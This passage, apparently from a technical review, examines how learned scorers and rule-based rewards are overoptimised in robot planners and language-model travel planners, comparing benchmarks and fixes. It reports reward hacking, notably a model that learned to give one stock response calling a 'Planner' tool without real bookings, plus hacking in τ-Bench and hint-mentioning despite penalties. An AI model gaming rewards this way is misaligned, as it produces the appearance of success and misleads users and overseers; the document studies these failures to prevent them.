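Watching the learned score would not have given a reliable warning either. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate for the whole episode rose while true return fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as extremal Goodhart, in which the arm moves into positions that the scorer overrates. With human labels, and on plate-slide, the estimate fell along with true return. In those cases, they suggest that the controller kept choosing plans that looked good and then abandoning them at the next step, which repeated the optimiser's curse throughout the episode. They present both explanations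 as interpretations.

Similar gaps appear when robots learn from a scorer through reinforcement learning. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a scorer trained for a simulated feeding robot. The scorer ordered 97.6 per cent of test pairs correctly, but robots trained on its score fed the person in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for robots trained on the true reward. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the scorer had learned to reward movement towards the back of the head, even past the mouth.

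*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a rising success rate hid an increase in one type of failure. A robot was trained to open the middle of several drawers, using a reward model that judged camera images. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. Its overall accuracy was high because most failures were clumsy attempts that were easy to recognise. Infeasible plans can similarly make a scorer look accurate before a feasibility gate removes them.

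Luo and colleagues propose a check on the robot's own attempts before training. On the drawer task, it compares the average score of wrong-drawer attempts with the average for all attempts. A higher average for the wrong-drawer attempts predicts that training will make the error more common. This check and a variant for a stacking task predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. Wrong-drawer failures also rose on a physical robot, from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials.

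### Which fixes worked

Bakshi and Bose tested several remedies on the scorers that hard search had exploited. The temperature λ stays at 0.01 in every row of the table except the last two, which have their own settings.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| χ² weights, one scorer | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
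| χ² weights, mean of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibration on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The χ² weights follow the cut-off rule from the theory. With the mean of five scorers, they helped both walkers but did little for the arm. At the same distance d, their returns were similar to those of the exponential weights, so they help mainly by making the planner search less hard.

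The cautious ensemble subtracts the standard deviation of five scorers' ratings from their mean. The planner using it opened the drawer in all 10 runs with synthetic labels, but only once with human labels. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the ensemble works when the search reaches unfamiliar positions on which the scorers disagree. However, all five scorers had learned from the same labels, and their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

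Calibration measures the scorer on the controller's own candidates. Someone ranks 100 pairs of them, and c is the share that the scorer orders the same way. The estimated correlation between score and true return is then

ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½))

The controller sets its temperature from this estimate, using the worst-case rule from the theory. If the scorer agrees on 75 pairs, ρ̂ is 0.71 and the controller searches moderately. At 52 pairs, ρ̂ is 0.06 and it hardly searches. At 50 or fewer, it gives every candidate the same weight.

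When an oracle ranked the pairs by true return, the calibrated controller succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the three arm settings. Bakshi and Bose call it the safest fix they tested, though its safety came mostly from searching less. Its averages of 840 on the drawer and 959 on plate-slide were no better than uniform averaging's 852 and 1,051, and were below the cloned policy's. With the human-label scorer, it did not search at all. It improved on the cloned policy on Hopper, but on the window task it gained less than harder search would have.

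A hundred pairs also give only a rough estimate. Chance shifts c by about 5 percentage points. Near c = ½, that changes ρ̂ by about 0.16, more than twice the drawer scorer's actual correlation.

A real robot has no oracle, so Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 drawer pairs themselves. With rankings from the author who had supplied the training labels, the controller searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. If the scorer has learned a labeller's mistake, that labeller will tend to confirm it during calibration. Random mistakes by an independent labeller lower the measured agreement, which makes the controller search less.

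Ties also contributed to the failure. Both people called about 70 per cent of the candidate pairs ties. That left about 30 clear-cut pairs, on which the scorer looked better than it was. After a statistical correction for the ties, the first author's rankings also led to success in all 10 runs.

New labels on the controller's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on the usual clips and half on clips from episodes planned with a first version of the scorer. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer instead of 504, though it still failed in 2 of 10 runs. With the cautious ensemble it scored 975 and succeeded every time, beating the cloned policy and matching the result from 2,000 ordinary labels. They tested this remedy only on the drawer. *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from other robots. Its scorer learned from the successes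 and failures of the policy it would later guide, and using it to choose among candidate actions raised the success rate by up to 13.6 percentage points.

### From robots to language-model planners

Work on language models shows the same gap between a scorer's benchmark accuracy and its usefulness in optimisation. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained copies of one language model against two judges whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three standard benchmarks. The learned reward rose for both copies, but one kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, retrained a scorer for image captions on checked examples of the caption writer's own successes and errors. The new scorer was better at choosing captions that did not mention absent objects, although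 its accuracy on reward benchmarks fell.

A developer of a travel planner should therefore test the scorer on itineraries that the planner writes for the same request, and have someone other than the original labellers rank them. Ties will probably be common. In comparisons between chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent, rising to 21.1 per cent for models of nearly equal quality. Forcing people to choose may not recover the missing order, because the drawer experiment recovered it from true returns that the labeller could not see.

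Repeated revision may deserve more caution than best-of-N. Bakshi and Bose also tested a search method, inspired by the robot planner *UBP2* (2026), that repeatedly generates new candidates around the best ones so far. It was the strongest method with the perfect scorer, but with the learned scorer it had the lowest returns on the arm, including a return of 68 and no successes on plate-slide. A language-model planner that rewrites its best drafts searches in a similar way, although nobody has shown that it fails as badly.

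The losses are unlikely to be the same size for a language-model planner. The robot chooses an action at each of 150 or 200 steps, so one bad choice can put it in a position where the scorer is even less reliable. A planner that writes 16 complete itineraries chooses only once. The robot scorers were also two-layer networks trained from scratch on hundreds or thousands of labels, whereas a language-model scorer starts with broad knowledge of its subject. The cloned policy was already close to the best possible return on the drawer and plate-slide tasks, so search could raise the return only slightly but could lower it a lot. A language model's first itinerary may leave more room for improvement.

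Most results come from 10 simulated runs, and the human labels come from two people. The thresholds, such as 1,200 labels for the drawer, are specific to particular tasks and scorers. Hard constraints could make ranking more difficult, because itineraries that all fit a tight budget may be very similar, and the scorer would have to choose among near-equal options that people often call ties.

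## Experiments on language-model planners with automatic constraint checks

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to the Lisbon planner because their travel and scheduling planner combines a language model, a learned preference score and hard constraints. Of these three, the robot controller had only the preference score.

A language model writes an initial population of plans, and another language model scores every step of each plan. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned this scorer on planning tasks and trained it with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In each generation, a language model rewrites fragments that score poorly or break a rule, using their scores and penalties as feedback.

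R(x) is the sum of the step scores, and F(x) is R(x) minus weighted penalties for violations of environmental feasibility, common sense and the hard constraints. Zhou and colleagues call R(x) alone a plan's fitness and introduce F as an evaluation metric, so the penalties may influence the search only through the rewriting feedback. F is a poor test of the result because it includes the learned score that the search optimised.

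The table compares the planner with seven alternatives. The first three columns give the percentage of successful plans on TravelPlanner, a travel benchmark, and on two tasks from Natural Plan, a scheduling benchmark. The last three give scores from three reward models. Figures are rounded to one decimal place.

| Method | TravelPlanner | Natural Plan, trips | Natural Plan, meetings | Llama 8B scorer | Gemma 2 2B scorer | Qwen2.5 7B scorer |
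|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Pass | 3.6 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| 1-Pass, "GPT-0" | 9.4 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 85.9 | 81.5 | 83.9 |
| Best-of-N | 55.3 | 74.8 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 81.6 | 84.2 |
| Sequential-Revision+ | 80.5 | 72.0 | 61.9 | 87.3 | 82.9 | 80.9 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 45.7 | 40.5 | 51.8 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 49.8 | 41.8 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
| EvoAgent | 75.7 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
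| Zhou and colleagues | 84.3 | 87.1 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 86.2 |

The new planner leads in every column. The paper labels the last three columns "human preference alignment", but no people judged the plans. The reward models also rank the seven alternatives differently. Tree-of-Thought, which explores several branches of reasoning, ranks last among them with the Llama reward model and first with the other two. Sequential-Revision+ ranks first with Llama and last with Qwen. The rank correlations between pairs of reward models, calculated before rounding, are 0.04, −0.07 and −0.50. Seven methods are too few for precise correlations, but these provide no evidence that the reward models measure the same thing.

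All three scorers rate the same method highest, by 1.6 to 2.5 points over the best alternative. This is some evidence of real improvement, unless they all overrate the kind of text that repeated rewriting produces. Breaking rules also seems to have little effect on the scores. The 1-Pass planner, which writes a single plan, succeeded on under 4 per cent of TravelPlanner requests, yet the Gemma scorer rated it above best-of-N, which succeeded on 55 per cent. The paper does not state which task's plans the scorers rated, so this comparison is only suggestive.

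The two-page paper also omits the penalty weights, the search budget and any curve of learned score against true value. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a high score could outweigh a violation, or whether the planner beat best-of-N because it evaluated more plans. The paper reports a single result at one search strength, so it is also unclear whether more search would have made the plans worse. The experiment neither demonstrates overoptimisation nor rules it out.

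Summing step scores could favour longer plans if each stop in an itinerary counts as a step. Five days with four stops a day, each scoring 0.8, would total 16, while five days with seven stops a day, each scoring 0.6, would total 21. In the paper's diagram, however, each day gets one score, so the planner can't gain by adding days when the request fixes the trip at five.

Summing scores also makes a fixed penalty less effective on long trips. Suppose each day scores between 0 and 1 and any violation subtracts 5 points. On a three-day trip, a plan that breaks a rule can outscore a compliant one by at most 3 points before the penalty, so it always loses. On a seven-day trip, the lead can reach 7 points, which exceeds the penalty. Dividing the sum by the number of steps would remove both problems, although the average can rise when the planner drops a pleasant but unremarkable stop.

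### What TravelPlanner checks

TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, has become the standard test for language-model travel planners. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, split into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The planner usually has to look up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a fixed database before it writes the itinerary.

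*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) lists the 13 constraints that the checker applies. Eight are commonsense constraints, for example that every place must exist in the database, no restaurant may appear twice, and each stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. The other five are hard constraints, which cover the budget and any wishes the traveller states about house rules, room type, cuisine and transport. The final pass rate is the share of requests for which the plan satisfies all 13. Researchers also report the share of individual constraints satisfied and the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in a given category.

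None of the 13 constraints measures how much the traveller would enjoy the trip, so a dull itinerary and an excellent one can both pass. They don't check opening hours either, so an itinerary can pass even if it schedules a museum visit when the museum is closed.

### One response for every request

A planner can also exploit a reward built entirely from constraint checks, with no preference scorer. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* describes such a case, in which the experimenters used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on TravelPlanner. The reward followed the benchmark's original rubric, which gives credit for "easy" constraints first and for "hard" ones only once a plan satisfies all the easy ones.

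The reward rose steadily during training, but when the experimenters read the transcripts, they found that the model was giving essentially the same response to every request. It had learned that calling a tool named Planner ended the conversation and, with certain wording, reliably earned a high reward. One request was for a seven-day trip from Punta Gorda to three cities in Wisconsin on a budget of $5,700. Without looking up any flights or hotels, the model called Planner with a short restatement of the request, including an instruction to stay within the budget.

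Training can favour such a stock response. Suppose it always earns a reward of 0.4, while a genuine attempt earns 1 when it succeeds, which happens one time in five, and 0.1 when it fails. Genuine attempts then average 0.28, so training moves the model towards the stock response, which never produces a usable trip.

Under the original rubric, a plan that failed one easy constraint got no credit for meeting hard ones. The experimenters fixed this by pairing each easy constraint with its related hard one. If a plan satisfies the easy constraint, the program immediately checks the hard one. For instance, after the planner books a restaurant, the program checks the traveller's dietary restrictions. The model can now earn credit for a hard constraint before it has satisfied every easy one, so it has more incentive to work on the hard constraints.

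The problem would have been visible in the final pass rate, since a response with no bookings cannot satisfy every constraint, and also in a comparison of responses to different requests. It did not show in the average reward because partial credit for the easy constraints made up nearly the whole score.

The same researchers ran into a similar problem in τ-Bench, a customer service simulation. They removed a tool that transferred the customer to a human agent because it consistently led to reward hacking.

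The experimenters also tried penalising the model for breaking an instruction. During training, the model received hints from a stronger model's successful attempts and an instruction never to mention them. A program subtracted 0.1 from the reward each time words such as "hint" or "secret" appeared. The penalty only slightly reduced the share of transcripts that mentioned the hints, and that share still rose as training went on. A larger penalty might have worked, but they report results for only one size.

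### Why partial credit can hold a planner back

Partial credit is useful because a weak planner may never write a fully correct plan from which to learn. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, tested how much of it two language models needed, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They trained both on 180 TravelPlanner requests with the reward

r = s·(λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P)

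Here s is 1 if the plan follows the required format and 0 otherwise, while c and h are the shares of common-sense and hard constraints that the plan satisfies. C is 1 if it satisfies every common-sense constraint, H is 1 if it satisfies every hard constraint, and P is 1 if it satisfies both sets.

Zhu and colleagues compared three reward settings. The dense reward sets all five weights to 1, the category reward keeps only the last three terms, and the sparse reward keeps only P. A curriculum moved from the dense reward to the sparse reward during training. The table gives the percentages of test plans after 500 training steps, averaged over five runs.

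| Model | Reward | All common-sense constraints | All hard constraints | All constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | dense | 69.0 | 46.2 | 39.9 |
| 8B | category | 30.2 | 48.6 | 13.3 |
| 8B | sparse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8B | curriculum | 57.9 | 38.2 | 27.1 |
| 32B | dense | 70.4 | 56.4 | 42.3 |
| 32B | category | 69.1 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| 32B | sparse | 71.9 | 48.2 | 44.3 |
| 32B | curriculum | 78.5 | 55.1 | 47.0 |

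The smaller model passed none of the test requests before training and learned nothing from the sparse reward. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at each request and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce when all eight earn zero. The larger model began with a pass rate of 0.6 per cent. At that rate, about one in twenty groups of eight contains a correct plan, which was apparently enough for the model to learn.

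Zhu and colleagues state that all the weightings preserve the same optimal policy. This is true if every request has a feasible plan, as the benchmark intends. A plan that satisfies everything earns the maximum on every term, so a planner that always writes such plans is optimal under any of the weightings.

But the claim applies only to a perfect planner, and training compares imperfect ones. Suppose a cautious planner always satisfies every common-sense constraint and half of the hard constraints, while a bold planner satisfies all the constraints in 40 per cent of its attempts and breaks the format in the rest.

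| | Dense reward | Category reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bold planner | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The dense reward gives a higher score to the planner that never produces an acceptable trip. It is therefore a hackable proxy for the pass rate by Skalse and colleagues' definition, although both have the same optimum. Training changes a planner in small steps and keeps the changes that raise the average reward. If every small step from cautious to bold behaviour lowers that average, training can stop at a planner that earns only partial credit and never reach the perfect one.

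Some additions to a reward avoid this problem. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a certain kind of intermediate reward cancels out over a complete episode, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. Zhu and colleagues cite this theorem, but their extra terms depend on the finished plan and do not cancel, so they can reverse the ranking of two planners.

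The results may include a case of settling. With the category reward, three of the smaller model's five runs collapsed, yet the model still delivered a plan for 99.9 per cent of requests, with almost no variation between runs. The share of plans that satisfied all the hard constraints averaged 48.6 per cent, with a margin of 16.3 points, so no run can have been near zero. The collapsed runs must therefore have kept producing well-formed plans, many of which satisfied every hard constraint but failed on common sense. These planners seem to have settled for the point for one category. Zhu and colleagues interpret the collapses more generally, as a sign that small models need dense feedback.

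The evidence is weaker for the larger model. The published averages add up to 3.39 out of 5 points for the version trained on the dense reward and 3.20 for the version trained on the sparse reward. The dense-reward version nevertheless had a lower final pass rate, at 42.3 per cent compared with 44.3. Partial credit would produce this pattern, but chance could easily explain it too, because the margins of error on the pass rates are 8 and 14 points.

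Partial credit held the planners back only temporarily. With longer training on the dense reward, the pass rate rose to 56.4 per cent for the smaller model and 56.9 per cent for the larger. The format requirement may have helped, because a plan scored zero unless it listed the transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day. A planner could not have scored by just restating the request.

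Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained models on tasks that the reward didn't cover. After 2,000 steps, both models had improved on most of these tasks. After 3,000, the smaller model was ahead of its untrained version on five of seven measures but had fallen behind on trip planning (from 12.9 to 10.7 per cent) and calendar scheduling (from 22.7 to 20.1). The planners had therefore learned more than the TravelPlanner rules, but nobody rated the itineraries that passed the checker, so it isn't known whether they had become better trips.

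### Pass rates since 2024

GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6 per cent of the 1,000 test requests when the benchmark appeared, and GPT-5 passed 21.2 per cent in 2025. Zhu and colleagues trained a much smaller model for the task, and it passed 56.9 per cent. In March 2026, Bui and colleagues reported 52.65 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model.

In July 2026, Qi, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.1 per cent in *CARL*, also with an 8-billion-parameter model. They used the 180 validation requests and supplied the travel information in advance, so their planner had an easier task. Zhu and colleagues note that Hao and colleagues reached 93.9 per cent in 2025 with a planner that hands the constraints to a formal solver. The trained planners all build on models from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

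*CARL* rewards the planner with one point for a valid plan, plus a small bonus for the KL divergence between what it would write with the constraints in the request and what it would write without them. This bonus is a proxy that encourages the planner to attend to the constraints. But it measures only how much they change the plan, so a planner could also earn it by reacting to a tight budget in the wrong way. With a weight of 0.001 on the bonus, the final pass rate was 11.1 points higher than after training without it.

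### Other ways to combine checks and preferences

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design that treats physical limits as a constraint on the search. Its robot puts groceries in a refrigerator the way the owner likes. A language model generates five descriptions of the owner's preference from two demonstrations, then chooses one using yes-or-no questions. The language model scores each plan by the percentage of objects whose placement fits that description, while a geometric model checks for collisions. The planner uses both results to revise the plan, aiming for a high score with few collisions.

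In the hardest real-robot scenarios, 96 per cent of objects had a collision-free place and 89 per cent satisfied the preference. However, Wang and colleagues measured satisfaction against the preference the system had inferred, which is the same proxy the planner optimised. In a separate benchmark of 100 cases, the inferred preference matched the true one only 58 per cent of the time, so a robot can score highly on satisfaction for arranging the refrigerator in a way its owner dislikes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their planner cannot guarantee that its plans meet the hard constraints.

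*HiMAP-Travel* uses a budget penalty during training and a monitor while the planner works. A coordinator divides the trip among separate planners for each day, and the shared part of the reward is

R = valid + α·Σ s(c) − β·max(0, cost − budget)

where "valid" is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise, and the terms s(c) represent softer preferences. Going over budget costs a plan the validity point as well as β for every dollar. Such a plan can still win if its preference terms are higher by more than 1 + β × the overspend. The monitor works more like a gate. It rejects any booking that would exceed the budget or repeat a venue, and the planner must then try something else.

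Removing the monitor lowered the pass rate on the validation requests from 52.8 to 43.2 per cent. With the monitor, 91 per cent of plans for five-day trips were still within budget on the last day, compared with 42 per cent for a planner that wrote the days in sequence. The remaining overspending might occur because the monitor tracks spending from the bookings that the planner proposes and misses a cost that the official checker includes.

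Another term in the reward looks easy to exploit. A day planner earns a bonus of 0.15 if a violation occurs within its first few tool calls. Bui and colleagues included the bonus to encourage early detection of hopeless assignments, but a planner that is likely to fail could collect it by overspending immediately. The final pass rate shows that this strategy did not become dominant, though it could have affected some of the failures.

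In *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the planner infers a traveller's preferences from past clicks, favourites and bookings. The reward for a finished plan is

R = format × (common sense + preference)

with one point deducted if any tool call fails. The format term acts as a gate, but common sense and preference are added together, so one can compensate for the other. If both are scored from 0 to 1, a plan with 0.5 for common sense and 0.8 for preference beats one with 1.0 and 0.2.

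The benchmark's creators generated the travel histories from known preference profiles, so a program can check whether a plan fits them. Cheng and colleagues also had a language model judge the plans. On the hardest tasks, their larger planner's pass rate was 5.0 per cent under the program's rules and 74.3 per cent under the judge. They attribute the difference to the judge's tolerance for variations in the output. Some tolerance may be reasonable when a plan must satisfy every one of up to 32 constraints. But a planner trained against this judge could make far more errors and still pass than one trained against the rules, and the benchmark figures alone do not show which evaluator is closer to what travellers want.

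*DeepTravel* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained for the Chinese transport company DiDi with an all-or-nothing reward. A language model first checks whether the itinerary is feasible in time and space and meets the request. If it passes, the model compares it with the result of every earlier search to look for invented or altered facts. The plan earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, so the planner can't earn partial credit for a plan that fails some of them. However, the language model that does the checking can make mistakes.

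Because the same checks also graded the offline tests, those tests would normally hide any exploitation of the checks' mistakes. Ning and colleagues therefore had people assess samples of the plans. In a sample of 200, the automatic and human verdicts agreed on 82 per cent. A second look found errors in 7 per cent of the human labels, which raised the estimated accuracy of the automatic checks to 89 per cent. The remaining errors include both good plans that the checks rejected and bad plans that they accepted, and a planner can exploit only the second kind.

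Human ratings of the planner itself are more reassuring. Reinforcement learning against fallible checks raised the share of plans that people accepted from 66 to 82 per cent for the larger model and from 58 to 70 per cent for the smaller one. The comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it cannot show whether quality had peaked in between or would fall with further training. Even so, it is a stronger test for reward hacking than the pass rates and component tests in the main experiments of *Planner-R1*, *HiMAP-Travel* and *Behavior2Trip*. Of these works, only *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* documents an exploit in detail.

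DiDi put the planner into its business-travel app in June 2025. Human annotators gave it a final pass rate of 82.6 per cent on requests from a three-month online test. Ning and colleagues count a plan as passing if it meets all seven of their criteria, but only 76.6 per cent of plans met the criterion for personal requirements. The two figures cannot describe the same set of plans, so the annotators may have applied that criterion only to requests that contained personal requirements.

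Annotators also look for failures in the live service. The developers then make the planner's instructions stricter or add the failed cases to its training data, and a product team tests each new version before release.

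## A travel planner in commercial use

Trip.com Group, an online travel company, has replaced the commercial language model in its trip-planning service with a smaller model that it trained on an automatic score. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) described the score and the first training experiments, and a 2026 revision added comparisons with GPT-5.4 and a live test on customers. Like the Lisbon planner, the system uses a language model to write itineraries, a program to reject unworkable ones, and a score fitted to people's choices to rank the rest.

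### A gate, then a weighted score

The program first checks the format. An itinerary must follow the required structure and take its flights, hotels and attractions from the data supplied with the request. The program then checks common sense, including opening hours, the order of events and clashes between sightseeing and travel. In the 2025 version, a plan that fails on format scores −3, and one that passes on format but fails on common sense scores 0. A plan that passes both checks scores

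R = 2 + Q + b·P

where Q measures general quality and P measures how well the trip fits the traveller's preferences. Both lie between 0 and 1. Every passing plan scores at least 2, so a high quality score can never lift a failing plan above a passing one.

Training is less strict than this ranking because it maximises an average. In one set of results, about 80 per cent of plans passed, with an average score of 2.89. Raising that average by 0.1 would have offset an increase of nearly 3 percentage points in the share of plans that broke a common-sense rule. However, the pass rate rose during training.

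Q is a weighted average of seven measures.

| Measure of quality | Weight | Rated by |
|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 10 hours of activity a day | 0.70 | program |
| Nearby attractions grouped together | 0.70 | program |
| One hotel per city | 0.50 | program |
| Good use of daytime hours | 0.40 | program |
| No repeated attractions | 0.20 | program |
| Variety of attractions | 0.20 | language model |
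| Famous landmarks | 0.10 | language model |

P depends on the kind of request. For requests that gave only a destination and a trip length, the developers added preferences for budget, pace, type of attraction and physical effort. A program checks all four, and b is 0.1. For requests in the traveller's own words, a language model rates how well the plan meets the request, and b is 1.4.

The budget is therefore not a hard constraint here. On a simple request, a plan that ignores it loses at most 0.03 points, and the program scores budget by the hotel's star rating instead of its price. Other rules also have gaps. The effort measure counts only hiking, mountain climbing, theme parks and cycling as exertion, so a long day of walking through museums counts as none. The grouping measure compares distances only within one itinerary, so tripling every distance would not change the result. The study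 gives no sign that the planner exploited these gaps, but it also does not report a search for such exploits.

### Fitting the score to expert choices

The weights come from the judgments of 203 travel professionals. Three language models wrote plans for 3,000 requests, and the developers discarded every plan that failed the gate, which left 1,468 pairs. Three experts who knew the destination judged each pair and could choose either plan or reject both. The developers then searched a coarse grid for the weights that matched the majority verdict on the most pairs.

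Every plan had passed the gate, so detecting infeasible plans could not raise the score's accuracy. The score matched the experts' preferences on 60.29 per cent of held-out pairs, while two experts agreed on 71.69 per cent and all three on 59 per cent. Resampling the pairs gave a 95 per cent interval of 53 to 67 per cent for the score's match rate.

After correcting for the experts' own errors, the developers estimate that the score is right 68.9 per cent of the time and a typical expert 83.9 per cent. Their formula treats the majority verdict of three experts as if it came from one. A majority is more reliable than a single expert, and allowing for this lowers the estimate for the score to about 63 per cent.

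The formula that Bakshi and Bose use for calibration converts 60 per cent agreement to a correlation of about 0.3, which justifies only limited search. The correlation may be even weaker among the planner's own attempts at one request, because those are probably more alike than plans by different models.

The gate also let through plans that the experts considered unacceptable. The published agreement statistics (Fleiss's kappa) imply that the experts would have agreed by chance 43 per cent of the time. That figure would be at least 50 per cent if they had always chosen one of the two plans, so at least 8 per cent of their verdicts must have rejected both.

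It is unclear which models wrote the plans that the experts judged. The 2025 version lists GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 alongside Qwen3-32B, while the revision lists GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Yet both report the same number of pairs for each combination and the same levels of expert agreement. The experts probably judged only one set of plans, so the weights may have been fitted to older models' plans.

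### Training on the rules alone

The developers started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 2,094 plans by a stronger model, all of which had passed the gate. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight plans for each of 3,493 simple requests.

Qu and colleagues left every term rated by a language model out of the reward in this second stage, citing Goodhart's law and speed. A planner trained against a language-model judge could learn to exploit the judge's errors, and the problem would then not show up in the same judge's ratings.

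DeepSeek took a similar precaution with its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. They did use learned preference scores for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. Models can also game rules, as the stock response in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* showed, but a developer can read and correct a rule much more easily than a neural network.

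Reinforcement learning mostly taught Trip.com's planner to pass both checks. In the 2025 results for free-form requests, it raised the share of plans that passed both from 65 to 71 per cent, while the average quality score of the passing plans fell from 3.56 to 3.52. For simple requests, the share rose from 77 to 80 per cent and the average score from 2.86 to 2.89. The planner barely raised its quality score, so it had little opportunity to exploit errors in the scoring.

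Training was also short. The planner saw each request once, which means about 55 updates if the revision's batch size of 64 counts requests. Zhu and colleagues trained their TravelPlanner models for 500 to 3,000 steps. The developers kept the best-performing version from a single training run and did not report whether expert opinion changed with longer training.

### Comparisons with GPT-5.4

The revision compares four versions of the 14-billion-parameter planner with GPT-5.4, using only requests for which both models' plans passed the gate. The developers used the full score, including the terms left out of training, to choose a winner from each pair of plans. Three experts also judged the pairs, and the developers kept only unanimous verdicts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that GPT-5.4 won, so lower figures are better for the planner.

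| Version of the planner | Simple requests, score | Simple requests, experts | Free-form requests, score | Free-form requests, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 78.5 |
| After imitation | 58.7 | 54.9 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| After imitating its own best plans | 51.5 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.9 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 51.3 |

The last two versions are alternatives, both built on the imitation model. All four versions rank in the same order by score and by the experts' judgement on both kinds of request. Under severe reward hacking, the score would have improved while the experts' preference shifted back towards GPT-5.4.

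The table is still compatible with a mild Goodhart effect. On simple requests, reinforcement learning lowered GPT-5.4's win rate by 12.8 points according to the score but by only 7.2 according to the experts. On free-form requests, the reductions were 13.7 and 10.1 points. By contrast, the first round of imitation, which did not select plans for their quality score, produced larger improvements in the experts' verdicts than in the score. Experts may therefore not have noticed some of what the planner gained by optimising the score, although they still preferred the result.

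The differences could also be due to chance. The study does not state how many pairs the experts judged, and its p-values are hard to reconcile with a simple count of wins. On free-form requests, such a count would require roughly 140 pairs for one comparison and more than 700 for another, but the test set has 219 requests. Keeping only unanimous verdicts also removes the close calls, where a score's errors are most likely to matter.

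The comparison also cannot show that leaving out the judge prevented hacking, because the developers did not train a second planner against the full score and have the same experts rate it. The score itself may be harder to exploit than a neural reward model, because it has only 13 fitted weights and most of its terms are simple formulas.

### What the rules leave out

Removing the language-model terms changes little on simple requests, where they account for about a tenth of the score range among passing plans. On free-form requests, they account for 63 per cent of that range.

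To measure the effect, the developers ranked the planning systems by the full score and by the rules alone, using only plans that passed the gate. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. τ was 0.85 on simple requests but −0.07 on free-form requests, where the rule-only ranking had almost no relation to the full one. Dropping only the rating for how well a plan does what the traveller asked gave a τ of 0.01.

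A reward made of rules thus gives a planner almost no incentive to do what a traveller asks in their own words. These free-form requests made up 38.3 per cent of the more than 300,000 requests in one month of the company's logs. The trained planner's scores on them fit this explanation, though the differences are tiny. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the rules (1.91 against 1.88) and lower on the language-model terms (2.11 against 2.15).

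The full score on free-form requests is mostly one language model's opinion, so the τ of −0.07 does not prove that the rules misjudge free-form plans. The experts also rated the planner more highly on these requests after rule-only training. The safeguard gives up any further improvement that a reward for following the request might have brought, and nobody has measured how large that improvement would be.

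Turning free-form requests into hard constraints is difficult. In one of the study's examples, a traveller to Beijing mentioned an all-day meeting and wanted to rest on Thursday. A system that translates requests into formal rules produced constraints requiring visits to attractions called "Meeting" and "Rest". The solver found no valid plan because these attractions didn't exist. In preliminary tests by Qu and colleagues, systems of this kind produced plans that passed the format check for only about 1 per cent of free-form requests.

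### The live test

The company then compared its planner with the closed commercial model that had previously handled all its traffic. In the test, the old model produced 425,784 itineraries and the new planner produced 113,783.

| | Old model | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that users accepted | 7.35% | 16.1% |
| Acceptance of plans that met the stated constraints | 18.9% | 32.6% |

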